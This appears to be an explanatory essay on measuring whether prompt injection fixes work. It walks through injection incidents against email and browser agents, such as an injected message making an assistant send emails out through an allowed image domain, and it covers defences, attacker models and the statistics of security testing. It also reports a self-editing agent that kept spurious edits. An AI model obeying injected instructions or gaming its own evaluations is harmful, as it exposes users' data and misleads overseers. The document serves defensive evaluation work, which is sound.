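# What It Would Take to Show That a Prompt Injection Fix Works

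## Prompt injection, fixes, and what "fixed" can mean

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI system processes, so that the system acts for the attacker. The injection is indirect when the text comes from outside data, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, rather than from the user. The term dates from 2022, and many language models have since become agents, connected to tools so that their output can send a message, open a file or make a payment. A successful injection once produced only a bad answer, but can now set off real actions, as Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, told a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company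 Barracuda had found hidden instructions in phishing emails that targeted the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient.

When the maker of a product learns of such a vulnerability, it makes a change and announces a fix. The evidence needed to justify the announcement depends on what the maker means by "fixed". The claim could be as narrow as saying that particular email no longer works, or as broad as saying no email will ever work.

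### One stream of text

An email assistant works from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever its tools fetch. The developer and the user have authority over it, but the sender of an email does not. A conventional program would take these inputs through separate channels. An agent holds them all in a single context, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Only separators, which are short labels such as "system" or "data", mark where one input ends and the next begins. The model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The labels are part of that sequence, so they influence the prediction but do not enforce the boundaries between inputs.

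Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries cure SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that prompt injection may never have such a cure, because a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions that a cure could enforce.

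In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent the labels internally. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the probes could learn only how the model represents the label. When they applied the probes to text whose style and label disagreed, the model's internal state matched the style. The model therefore represents a command on a web page that sounds like the user much as it would represent the user's own command. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

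An assistant may ignore an injection because it recognises the text as outside data, in which case new phrasing should not help the attacker. But if it ignores the injection only because the text resembles attacks from its training, new phrasing might well get past the fix. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely on this kind of matching.

### The email assistant and four families of fix

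Suppose a company sells an email assistant. A user asks it to summarise their unread messages. One of them, from a stranger, includes a paragraph telling the assistant to forward a confidential file to an outside address, and the assistant forwards the file. The user complains, and the company investigates and releases a fix some days later.

Real products have failed in much this way. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that when a user asked the Superhuman assistant to summarise recent mail, an injected message led it to submit content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman issued a fix. OpenAI's post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), gives a hypothetical case in which an attacker steals tax documents.

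A fix is any change meant to stop a known injection, and the maker can choose from four families.

- Prompt wording tells the model more firmly which text to obey. The developer might mark off the outside data, or repeat the user's request after it.
- Retraining exposes the model to many injections and adjusts its weights until it ignores them and carries on with the task.
- Filters inspect text on its way to the model and block whatever resembles an attack.
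- Restrictions in the surrounding software limit what the assistant can do, whatever the model outputs. Ordinary code might refuse to send files to unknown addresses, or ask the user first.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A filter that detects injected text may be responding to typical attack wording, so its test score doesn't measure whether the text would have controlled the assistant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble ordinary deceptive business email and are about as hard to detect as a lie.

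David C would put most of the effort into restrictions, since they work even when the model is fooled. Restrictions can still have gaps, though. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the list already contained the commands the injection needed. Developers also combine different kinds of fixes. The Atlas update of December 2025 paired a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. Testers have to test such a product as a whole, since a result for the model alone could understate or overstate the product's security.

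### A fix must leave the assistant useful

An assistant that refused to open any email would pass every security test, so any claim that a fix works also requires measuring whether the user's task still gets done. That condition is harder to meet than in jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse. In the email case, the user's request is innocent and the hostile paragraph is among the messages the assistant must read to write the summary, so stopping would protect the file but leave the user without a summary.

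*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into three requirements. Under attack, the agent should not carry out the injected task, and it should still complete the user's task. With no attack, it should complete tasks about as often as it did before the fix.

A fix can easily make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In one study, He and colleagues retrained two small open models to resist injections, then gave them 97 tasks without injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. Training the models to imitate correct actions cut the completion rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 40% to about 16%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 62% to between 49% and 54%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, lowered Qwen's rate by as little as one percentage point but still reduced Llama's to 30% or lower. Both models were weak to begin with, so these figures are a poor guide to how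 a commercial assistant would perform. The loss is also at least partly avoidable, since the training method that He and colleagues propose kept completion rates close to their starting levels. But a developer who publishes only a falling attack rate leaves out whether the model can still do its ordinary work.

### What an attack success rate counts

The same prompt injection email can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday with no fix in between. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that outputs vary even when the software always takes the most likely token. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded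 numbers, which can change the output.

Random variation between runs has a large effect on security tests. OpenAI describes an injection email, reported by outside researchers in 2025 and much like the stranger's message, that worked in 50% of tests. An unfixed product would pass a single replay of that email half the time. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their users, the model Qwen3.5-9B complied with injections in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases across three runs that differed only in their random seeds. A maker who ran the test once before and once after a fix that did nothing could have reported an 11-point improvement. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) complain that benchmarks typically report one run or an average. They ask for repeated runs, with the worst case and the frequency of serious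 failures reported separately.

A trial is one run of one attack in a test, and an attempt is one run by a real attacker. A scenario pairs a user's task with a harmful action the attacker wants, in a given setting. For example, the user might want their mail summarised while the attacker wants a file forwarded. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of trials, or of scenarios, in which the attack succeeds. The choice between the two can change the result greatly. If there are twenty scenarios with ten trials each, and one trial succeeds in each scenario, the rate is 10% by trials but 100% by scenarios, because every scenario had at least one success.

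*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a jailbreaking study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The comparison was flawed because the study's own method could pick the most promising of 392 responses for each goal, while the rival got only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues ask anyone who reports a success rate to state what counts as success, which attack goals the test draws on, and what the attacker knows and can do. For the email assistant, success might mean that the file arrives at the outside address, or only that the model tries to send it. A software restriction will lower the attack success rate only under the first definition.

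### Three types of attacker

The literature on defences uses "adaptive" in two senses. He et al. point out that machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security practitioners use it for one who refines the attack through repeated contact with the target. Nasr, Carlini et al. (2025) got past twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They emphasise the first sense, though their attackers also search at length. OpenAI uses the second sense when it describes human attackers who try strategies and learn from the outcomes. He et al. replace "adaptive" with a separate term for each sense, and their terms are worth keeping.

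A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the system under test. Replaying the stranger's email is a static attack, and so is running a published collection of a thousand injections.

A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the fix works and designs attacks to get around it. For example, if the release notes mention a new filter, the attacker starts by asking what such filters miss.

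An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an injection, observes the result and revises it, over many attempts. If the target is an email assistant sold to the public, the attacker needs little more than a subscription, because they can test injections on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked. The extent of the search depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, or the amount of time and money, that a tester assumes the attacker has.

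A maker who reports resistance to "adaptive attacks" should say whether the testers knew how the fix worked, searched for attacks that beat it, or did both.

### Five claims

"We have fixed it" could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. The message claim: the reported message no longer works.
2. The strategy claim: the attack strategy behind the message, the way it gets its instruction obeyed, no longer works in any wording.
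3. The rate claim: the success rate per attempt is below a stated number for a stated mix of attacks.
4. The budget claim: no attacker with a stated attempt budget succeeds.
5. The impossibility claim: no attack can succeed.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the next. The maker who replays the stranger's email many times and sees no file leave has good support for the message claim but has learned little about the strategy. *GitInject* (2026), a study of injections against automated coding assistants, had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. All twenty paraphrases worked in the project's configuration file, but all twenty failed in the description of a proposed code change, as the originals had. The outcome depended on where the text was placed rather than how it was worded, so blocking either original message would not have stopped its paraphrases from working.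 The test covered one model and one workflow, with a single run per paraphrase.

Failed paraphrases also don't prove that a strategy no longer works. When Ye and colleagues rewrote a set of attacks on chat models to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%, so the attacks had depended mostly on the style. A tester who carelessly dropped the style while paraphrasing those attacks would have wrongly credited the fix for their failure.

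Even if a fix really does close one strategy, the attacker has others. He and colleagues warn that training on thousands of rephrased versions of one strategy may patch only a single weakness. A claim about the attack success rate has to cover a mix of attacks, and it holds only for that mix. NIST, the US standards institute, gave an early example in January 2025. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once testers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model. Both measurements were sound, but they covered different mixes of attacks.

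A low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which Chouldechova and colleagues calculate reaches 98% after 392 attempts. An average can also hide a strategy that always works. If a test uses 200 strategies in equal shares, and 199 never work while one always does, the measured rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds the working strategy needs only one email. The rate claim could be true in this case and the strategy claim false, if the stranger's message happened to use that strategy. Because outputs vary, the budget claim needs to include the probability, small but rarely zero, that an attacker with that budget succeeds.

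*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) provides evidence of roughly the budget kind. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant and extract a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. However, he had told the assistant not to reply to email, although it could, so most senders got no reply to learn from, and the test did not cover an assistant whose job includes replying. The result is encouraging for that set-up and that crowd, but it does not rule out a later attack succeeding if the sender has more patience or a better idea.

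No number of trials can show that an attack is impossible, so that claim needs an argument from how the system is built. Parameterised queries supply one for SQL injection. Nobody has an equivalent for the model inside an agent, and OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". A maker might still defend a narrower claim, that no email can make the assistant send a file outside the company, by pointing to code that blocks every outward route. That argument fails if the maker has missed a route. Superhuman's software restricted the sites from which the assistant's output could load images, but the list of permitted sites included a Google address. Willison explains that Google Forms are hosted at that address and store any data an image request carries, so loading an image could also send the contents of emails out.

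## Clean test runs: how many trials without a successful attack

Suppose the company behind the email assistant has retrained its model and wants to make the rate claim that fewer than 1 injection in 100 succeeds. Its testers run a mix of attacks against the new version, and none works. Reliability engineers have a standard method for weighing such a result, called a zero-failure test. The tester fixes the number of trials in advance, and the product passes only if it never fails. Here, a failure is a successful attack.

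### The zero-failure formula

Let *p* be the true attack success rate per trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* are clean, meaning that no attack succeeds, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A product with a 1% attack success rate gets through 100 trials cleanly 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are poor evidence that the rate is below 1%.

The tester needs enough trials that a product at the limit would rarely get through. At a confidence level *C* of 95%, such a product may pass at most 5% of the time, so the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

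*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials.

Solving the same equation for *p* gives the upper confidence bound, the highest attack success rate still compatible with the results. After *n* clean trials, the bound is 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It puts the rate below about 1% after 300 clean trials and below about 0.1% after 3,000. One developer has published a result of 0 in 129 for a browser agent, which gives a bound of 2.3%.

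All of this assumes that the trials are independent, so that each clean result is new evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the last, has run only one trial. It also assumes that the testers draw their attacks from the mix the product will face. When Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a commercial filter, two fixed attack templates never succeeded, but attacks written by a trained model succeeded in 12.59% of trials. The 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's assistant would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for emails like the ones the senders wrote.

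### Allowing one or two successful attacks

A zero-failure test limits false passes (accepting a fix that is too weak) but does little to prevent false fails (rejecting a fix that is good enough). Suppose the true attack success rate after a fix is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit the company wants to show it meets. The probability of no successful attacks in 299 trials is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so the company would reject the fix about one time in four.

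The remedy is a longer test that tolerates a successful attack or two. If the plan allows one, the probability of passing is the chance of no successes plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The tester looks for the smallest *n* that brings this down to 5% when *p* is at the limit. A plan that allows two adds a third term. These are the trials needed at 95% confidence:

| To show a success rate below | No successful attack allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
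|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The fix with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 473-trial plan 92% of the time and the 628-trial plan 97% of the time. Roughly doubling the length of the test cuts the false-fail risk from 26% to 3%, while the false-pass risk stays at 5%. The tester has to choose the plan before starting, because switching to the plan that allows one success after seeing an attack succeed in trial 250, for example, raises the risk of a false pass.

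The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the attack success rate after any number of successful attacks. The exact bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing that many successes or fewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that this bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

Showing that one version is better than another takes far more trials than showing that a single version's attack success rate is below some limit. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials on each version. A company therefore needs a much bigger test to claim that it has halved an already low success rate than to claim that the rate is below 1%.

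### Retesting the original exploit

After a fix, most companies first replay the reported attack. Suppose the stranger's email made the old assistant forward the file in 20% of runs. The testers replay it five times against the new version, and the assistant never forwards the file. If the fix did nothing, they would still see this result with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The zero-failure formula applies here too, with the old success rate as the limit. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, testers need 14 clean reruns for 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. They need five for an email that used to work half the time, like the one OpenAI described, and 59 for one that used to work 5% of the time. An unreliable exploit needs more reruns than a reliable one, even though it looks less serious.

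These numbers depend on knowing the old rate, which is usually estimated from a handful of runs. If the 20% comes from two successes in ten, the testers should compare the two sets of runs directly. If the fix changed nothing, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among all the runs, and the chance that both fell before the fix is 45 divided by the number of possible pairs of runs. That chance drops below 5% only after 33 clean reruns, more than twice as many as the simple formula suggests. Running the old version a few dozen more times would easily reduce the uncertainty, if the company has kept a copy.

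The run in which somebody discovered the exploit should not count towards the old rate, since nobody would have reported the email if that run had failed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found a related effect in jailbreaking. They compared prompts that an attack program kept after one success with prompts it kept only after ten successes in a row. When a prompt then had to pass ten further checks, the second group's success rate was 12 to 30 percentage points higher, because many prompts in the first group had been kept after a lucky success. An exploit that first succeeded by luck will tend to do worse on a rerun even if nobody has fixed anything.

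### A clean result from a benchmark

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a clean result to which these bounds apply. The benchmark tests agents that help run computer networks. The agent reads a support ticket, alert or log, which may contain injected instructions, and then chooses a tool. The most dangerous tool changes the network's configuration. Without a defence, three small open models chose an unsafe action in 198 of 240 attack trials. Four defences that relied on prompt wording or a second call to the model reduced the rate to between 10% and 26%.

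The strongest defence was a check in the surrounding software. Before a configuration change went ahead, ordinary code compared it with the official record of approved changes, which the attacker could not edit. With this check in place, the agents took no unsafe action in 240 trials, and all 30 legitimate changes in a separate set still went through. A cruder rule, which banned the dangerous tool, blocked all 30 legitimate changes.

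Shayoni and colleagues report an upper bound of 1.58% for the gate, using the Wilson method, which is an approximation. The Wilson interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends, so its upper end corresponds to 97.5% confidence. The exact bound at that level is 1.53%. At 95% confidence on the upper end alone, the exact bound is 1.24% and the rule of three gives 1.25%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

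It matters more that the 240 trials were 80 scenarios, each run once on each of the three models. For any one model the result is 0 of 80, which gives a bound of 3.7%. Pooling the models makes sense only if the defence works equally well on all of them, and one of the other defences did not. That defence made a second call to the same model to ask whether the proposed action was safe. Unsafe actions got through in none of 80 trials on Llama 3.1 8B, but in 23 of 80 on Qwen2.5 7B.

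Shayoni and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most likely output. Repeating the same 80 scenarios would then mostly reproduce the same answers and add little evidence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) accepts temperature 0 as a control but advises against using it as the only test when the deployed product samples its output at random.

Some clean trials do not test the fix. In 42 of the 240 trials, the undefended models chose a safe action anyway, so the gate had nothing to stop. That leaves 0 successful attacks in 198 trials, which raises the gate's bound to 1.5%. In other tests, the injection may never reach the agent, for example because the agent did not open the relevant email. A run may also crash before the outcome is clear. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, records such runs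 separately. If 60 of 299 "clean" runs never delivered the injection, the tester has 239 trials of the fix and a bound of 1.2% instead of 1%.

### When the judge misses successful attacks

When there are thousands of trials, a program or a second language model, known as a judge, usually decides whether each attack succeeded. If the judge catches only a share *s* of the successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, the testers see a success rate of *s* × *p* instead of the true rate *p*, so they have to divide their bound by *s*. With a judge that catches 80% of successes, 299 clean trials show only that the true rate is below about 1.25%, and a bound of 1% takes 373 trials. With a judge that catches 20%, 299 clean trials give a bound of about 5%, and a bound of 1% takes about 1,500.

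*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from examples that people have labelled. A judge that catches 45 of 50 known successes has a measured rate of 90%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 80%. It is therefore safer to divide the upper bound on the attack success rate by 0.8 than by 0.9. If that upper bound also has 95% confidence, the combined result is only guaranteed to have 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

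If a judge catches almost no failures, no correction can make its clean result informative. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model acting as judge was only partly at fault. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had connected the pass-or-fail signal only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of the notes counted. These were ordinary product defects, not attacks, but a security test could easily go wrong in the same way.

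Testers can check their whole set-up by running it on a system known to be vulnerable. The obvious choice is the old version of the product. If they run the same attacks on the old version and the judge reports no successes, the clean result on the new version is no evidence that the fix works.

A judge that checks the state of the test environment avoids some of these problems. The testers of the email assistant can look for the file in the attacker's test inbox. Even then, the definition of success can be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) reports that the benchmark AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if every change happens exactly as intended. If the attacker wants all of the user's unread mail and the agent forwards most of it, AgentDojo records a failed attack, though most users would consider it successful.

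False alarms cause the opposite error, making a working fix fail the test. In *PISmith* (2026), two people checked a language model's verdicts on 200 injection attempts and disagreed with four, all of which the model had wrongly or doubtfully counted as successes. That is a good judge by most standards, but if a judge raised a false alarm on 2% of failed attacks, even a perfect fix would pass a 299-trial test only about 0.2% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for adjusting the pass mark to allow for both kinds of error. When successes are rare, it is simpler to have a person review every alarm. At that 2% rate, a perfect fix would produce about six in 299 trials. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of trials that raised no alarm, which nobody has a reason to reread.

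### What to believe after a clean test

A 95% confidence level means that a product at the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a good fix was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines that prior plausibility with the test result.

In the simplest version, the tester begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the rate is below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same as the zero-failure formula. For example, 298 clean trials give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. The chance that the next *k* attempts will all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1), so after 299 clean trials, the chance that the next 299 attempts will all fail is only about one half.

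Few people who know the product would start from that position, though. Suppose the company thinks its fix either removed the vulnerability completely or left a success rate of 1%. A fix that left 1% would still give 299 clean trials 5% of the time, so a clean test shifts the odds against that possibility by a factor of about 20. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, the chance that the fix left 1% falls to 5%. The same result should move a sceptic who put that chance at 90%, perhaps because earlier fixes to the product had failed, to 31%, and an optimist who put it at 10% to 0.5%.

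The clean result is even weaker evidence if the alternative is a rate of 0.5% instead of zero. The 299 clean trials then shift the odds by a factor of only 4.5, because a product with a rate of 0.5% would often have failed the test too. Kaur uses this comparison to calculate how many clean trials a decision needs. If releasing an unsafe product is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, the decision needs 915 clean trials to favour 0.5% over 1%. The number rises to 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and to 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower.

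The starting belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how much support a developer's past record can provide. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no view about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last four fixes all held could claim a five-in-six chance that the next one will hold, and even that assumes the new problem resembles the old ones. The company cannot simply count clean trials it ran on an earlier version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce new faults, and that only a long run without failures after the repair can rule them out. Retraining is an especially sweeping repair because it can change the model's behaviour on any input.

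### Many attempts, and the limits of testing

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A product with a rate only slightly below 1% can pass the 299-trial test.

Suppose the company expects 10,000 attempts, perhaps one email to each of 10,000 customers, and wants the risk of even one success to stay below 1%. The success rate per attempt can then be at most about one in a million. To show this at 95% confidence, the company needs about three million clean trials, or about 298 for every attempt it expects.

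Engineers reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered whether repairing faults as they appeared would shorten the wait. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate per input from 98% to below 0.1%. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

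Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves the product less than the one before. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

An email assistant is much quicker to test than an aircraft. If a trial takes one minute, a thousand copies running in parallel could complete three million trials in about two days, so computing time is not always the obstacle. The testers would also need three million independent draws from the attacks the product will face, and replaying a thousand known injections 3,000 times each would not provide them. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling. With that many trials, if the success rate in question is below about 1 in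 70,000, even a test with no successful attacks cannot double the odds that the true rate is half as high.

Someone who claims a lower failure rate than testing can show needs another source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system whose median time to first failure must be a million hours, but whose developer can run only a thousand hours of testing. Even a test with no failures makes little difference. An observer will believe afterward that the system meets the requirement only if they essentially believed it before the test began.

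## Sequential tests: when to stop, and what to do after a failed fix

A zero-failure test sets the number of trials in advance. In practice, testers watch the results arrive, and when an attack succeeds late in a long run, it is tempting to add more trials to see whether the average attack success rate comes back down.

### Stopping at a good moment

Suppose the testers of the email assistant plan 299 trials to show a success rate below 1%, and one attack succeeds. They switch to the plan that allows one success, which takes 473 trials. A second attack succeeds, so they switch to the plan that allows two, which takes 628. Each plan on its own has a false-pass risk of 5%. But testers who move from one plan to the next give the product three chances to pass, and a product with a true success rate of 1% will pass 9.3% of the time.

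Statisticians call this optional stopping. If testers can keep extending the test indefinitely, a product exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually, because a lucky stretch will briefly push the upper confidence bound below 1%. Francis Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher who later disowned her findings recalled that adding subjects in small batches had seemed like a way to save money.

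Saving money is still a reasonable aim, and a test can allow early looks at the results if its pass mark accounts for them.

### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the classic solution, the sequential probability ratio test. The testers choose an acceptable success rate *p*₀ and an unacceptable one *p*₁. After every trial, they work out how many times more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. With *s* successful attacks and *c* clean trials, this ratio is

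*R* = (*p*₁/*p*₀)ˢ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ᶜ.

The testers reject the fix if *R* rises to an upper boundary *A*, accept it if *R* falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise run another trial.

The boundaries follow from the error risks. Let α be the false-fail risk at *p*₀ and β the false-pass risk at *p*₁. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least *A* times as probable at *p*₁ as at *p*₀. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ *A*α, so *A* can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for sequences that end in acceptance gives β ≤ *B*(1 − α), so *B* must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald set both boundaries equal to these limits.

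If the email assistant's testers treat a 0.1% attack success rate as acceptable and 1% as unacceptable, and set each risk at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. A successful attack multiplies *R* by 10. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which lowers ln *R* by about 0.00905. Without any successes, *R* reaches 1/19 after ln 19 / 0.00905 = 325.4 trials, so the testers accept the fix after 326. One success adds ln 10 / 0.00905, or about 254, to the number of clean trials they need.

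| Successful attacks so far | Accept after this many clean trials | Reject if the latest success came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | – |
| 2 | 835 | the first 183 clean trials |
| 3 | 1,089 | the first 437 clean trials |

Wald's test needs 27 more trials than the 299-trial test to pass a perfect fix, because it can continue after a successful attack. The closest fixed plan runs 628 trials and allows up to two successes, with a false-pass risk of 5% and a false-fail risk of 3%. Wald's test has actual risks of 5.1% and 2.3%, which differ from the 5% targets because a successful attack usually carries *R* well past the upper boundary. On average, the test takes about 410 trials for a fix with a true rate of 0.1% and about 250 for one with a rate of 1%.

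No test with the same error risks needs fewer trials on average than Wald's sequential test when the true rate is one of the two being compared. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents to check whether an update has made them less reliable. To tell a 90% task success rate from an 80% one, a fixed test takes about 109 trials. The sequential test takes about 52 if the agent's rate is still 90% and about 34 if it has fallen to 80%.

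An assistant whose true attack success rate lies between the two chosen rates could easily pass or fail. At a true rate of 0.4%, for example, it passes a little more than half the time, so the company should not report a pass as evidence that the rate is 0.1%.

Testers who want to stop early also have to shuffle the attacks first. If they run one attack strategy at a time, they could accept the fix after 326 trials without having reached the strategy that works. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a reactor test whose engineers found it convenient to run the simulated emergencies in batches by type, and conclude that such a test has to run to its full length.

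### Patch, test, fail, patch again

When a fix fails its test, the company usually changes it and tests again. Suppose it produces five weak fixes in a row, each with a true success rate of 1%, and gives each a fresh test with a 5% risk of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The company then releases that one with a certificate that looks valid. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ for *G* versions that each pass with probability η. This chance approaches one as *G* grows.

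*PACE* (2026) shows the same process in an agent that edits itself. When the agent kept every edit that seemed to raise its score, it adopted about 15 over a run, and its accuracy on fresh questions ended lower than it started. When each edit had to pass a sequential test first, the agent adopted almost none. Another experiment included one real improvement, which the agent using the test found at every setting. Without the test, 33–53% of the edits the agent kept were spurious.

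The standard remedy is to treat the 5% as an allowance for the whole series of fixes. A company that plans at most five can give each a false-pass risk of 1%. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it needs shares that shrink fast enough to add up to 5% however long the series runs. Sun and colleagues give version *r* a share of 6/(π²*r*²), since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. Another schedule simply halves the allowance each time. With a limit of 1% and no successes allowed, a fix must then survive this many trials:

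| Fix | 5% every time | 1% each, five at most | Shares of 6/(π²*r*²) | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 299 | 459 | 348 | 368 |
| Second | 299 | 459 | 486 | 437 |
| Third | 299 | 459 | 567 | 505 |
| Fifth | 299 | 459 | 668 | 643 |
| Tenth | 299 | – | 806 | 988 |

The extra trials take little effort compared with what the company gets for them, but they make a good fix more likely to fail the test. A fifth fix with a true attack success rate of 0.1% has only a 51% chance of getting through 668 trials without a successful attack. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report how often a good update would pass as well as how often a bad one would. Allowing one or two successful attacks makes a good fix more likely to pass, as it did for a single test, but requires still more trials.

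deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, describes a more forgiving scheme called alpha-investing. The developer spends part of an allowance on each test, loses it if the product fails, and earns some back if it passes. This limits the expected share of bad products among those that pass, roughly speaking, but it doesn't limit the chance that any bad product passes. A regulator overseeing hundreds of products might accept that. For a single vulnerability in a single assistant, one false pass is enough to put customers at risk, so the stricter schedules fit better. deVadoss also warns that a firm can win a fresh allowance by splitting one deployment into several. A company could do much the same by declaring each bypass a new vulnerability, so it should decide before the first test which fixes belong to the series.

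### How long the retest should be

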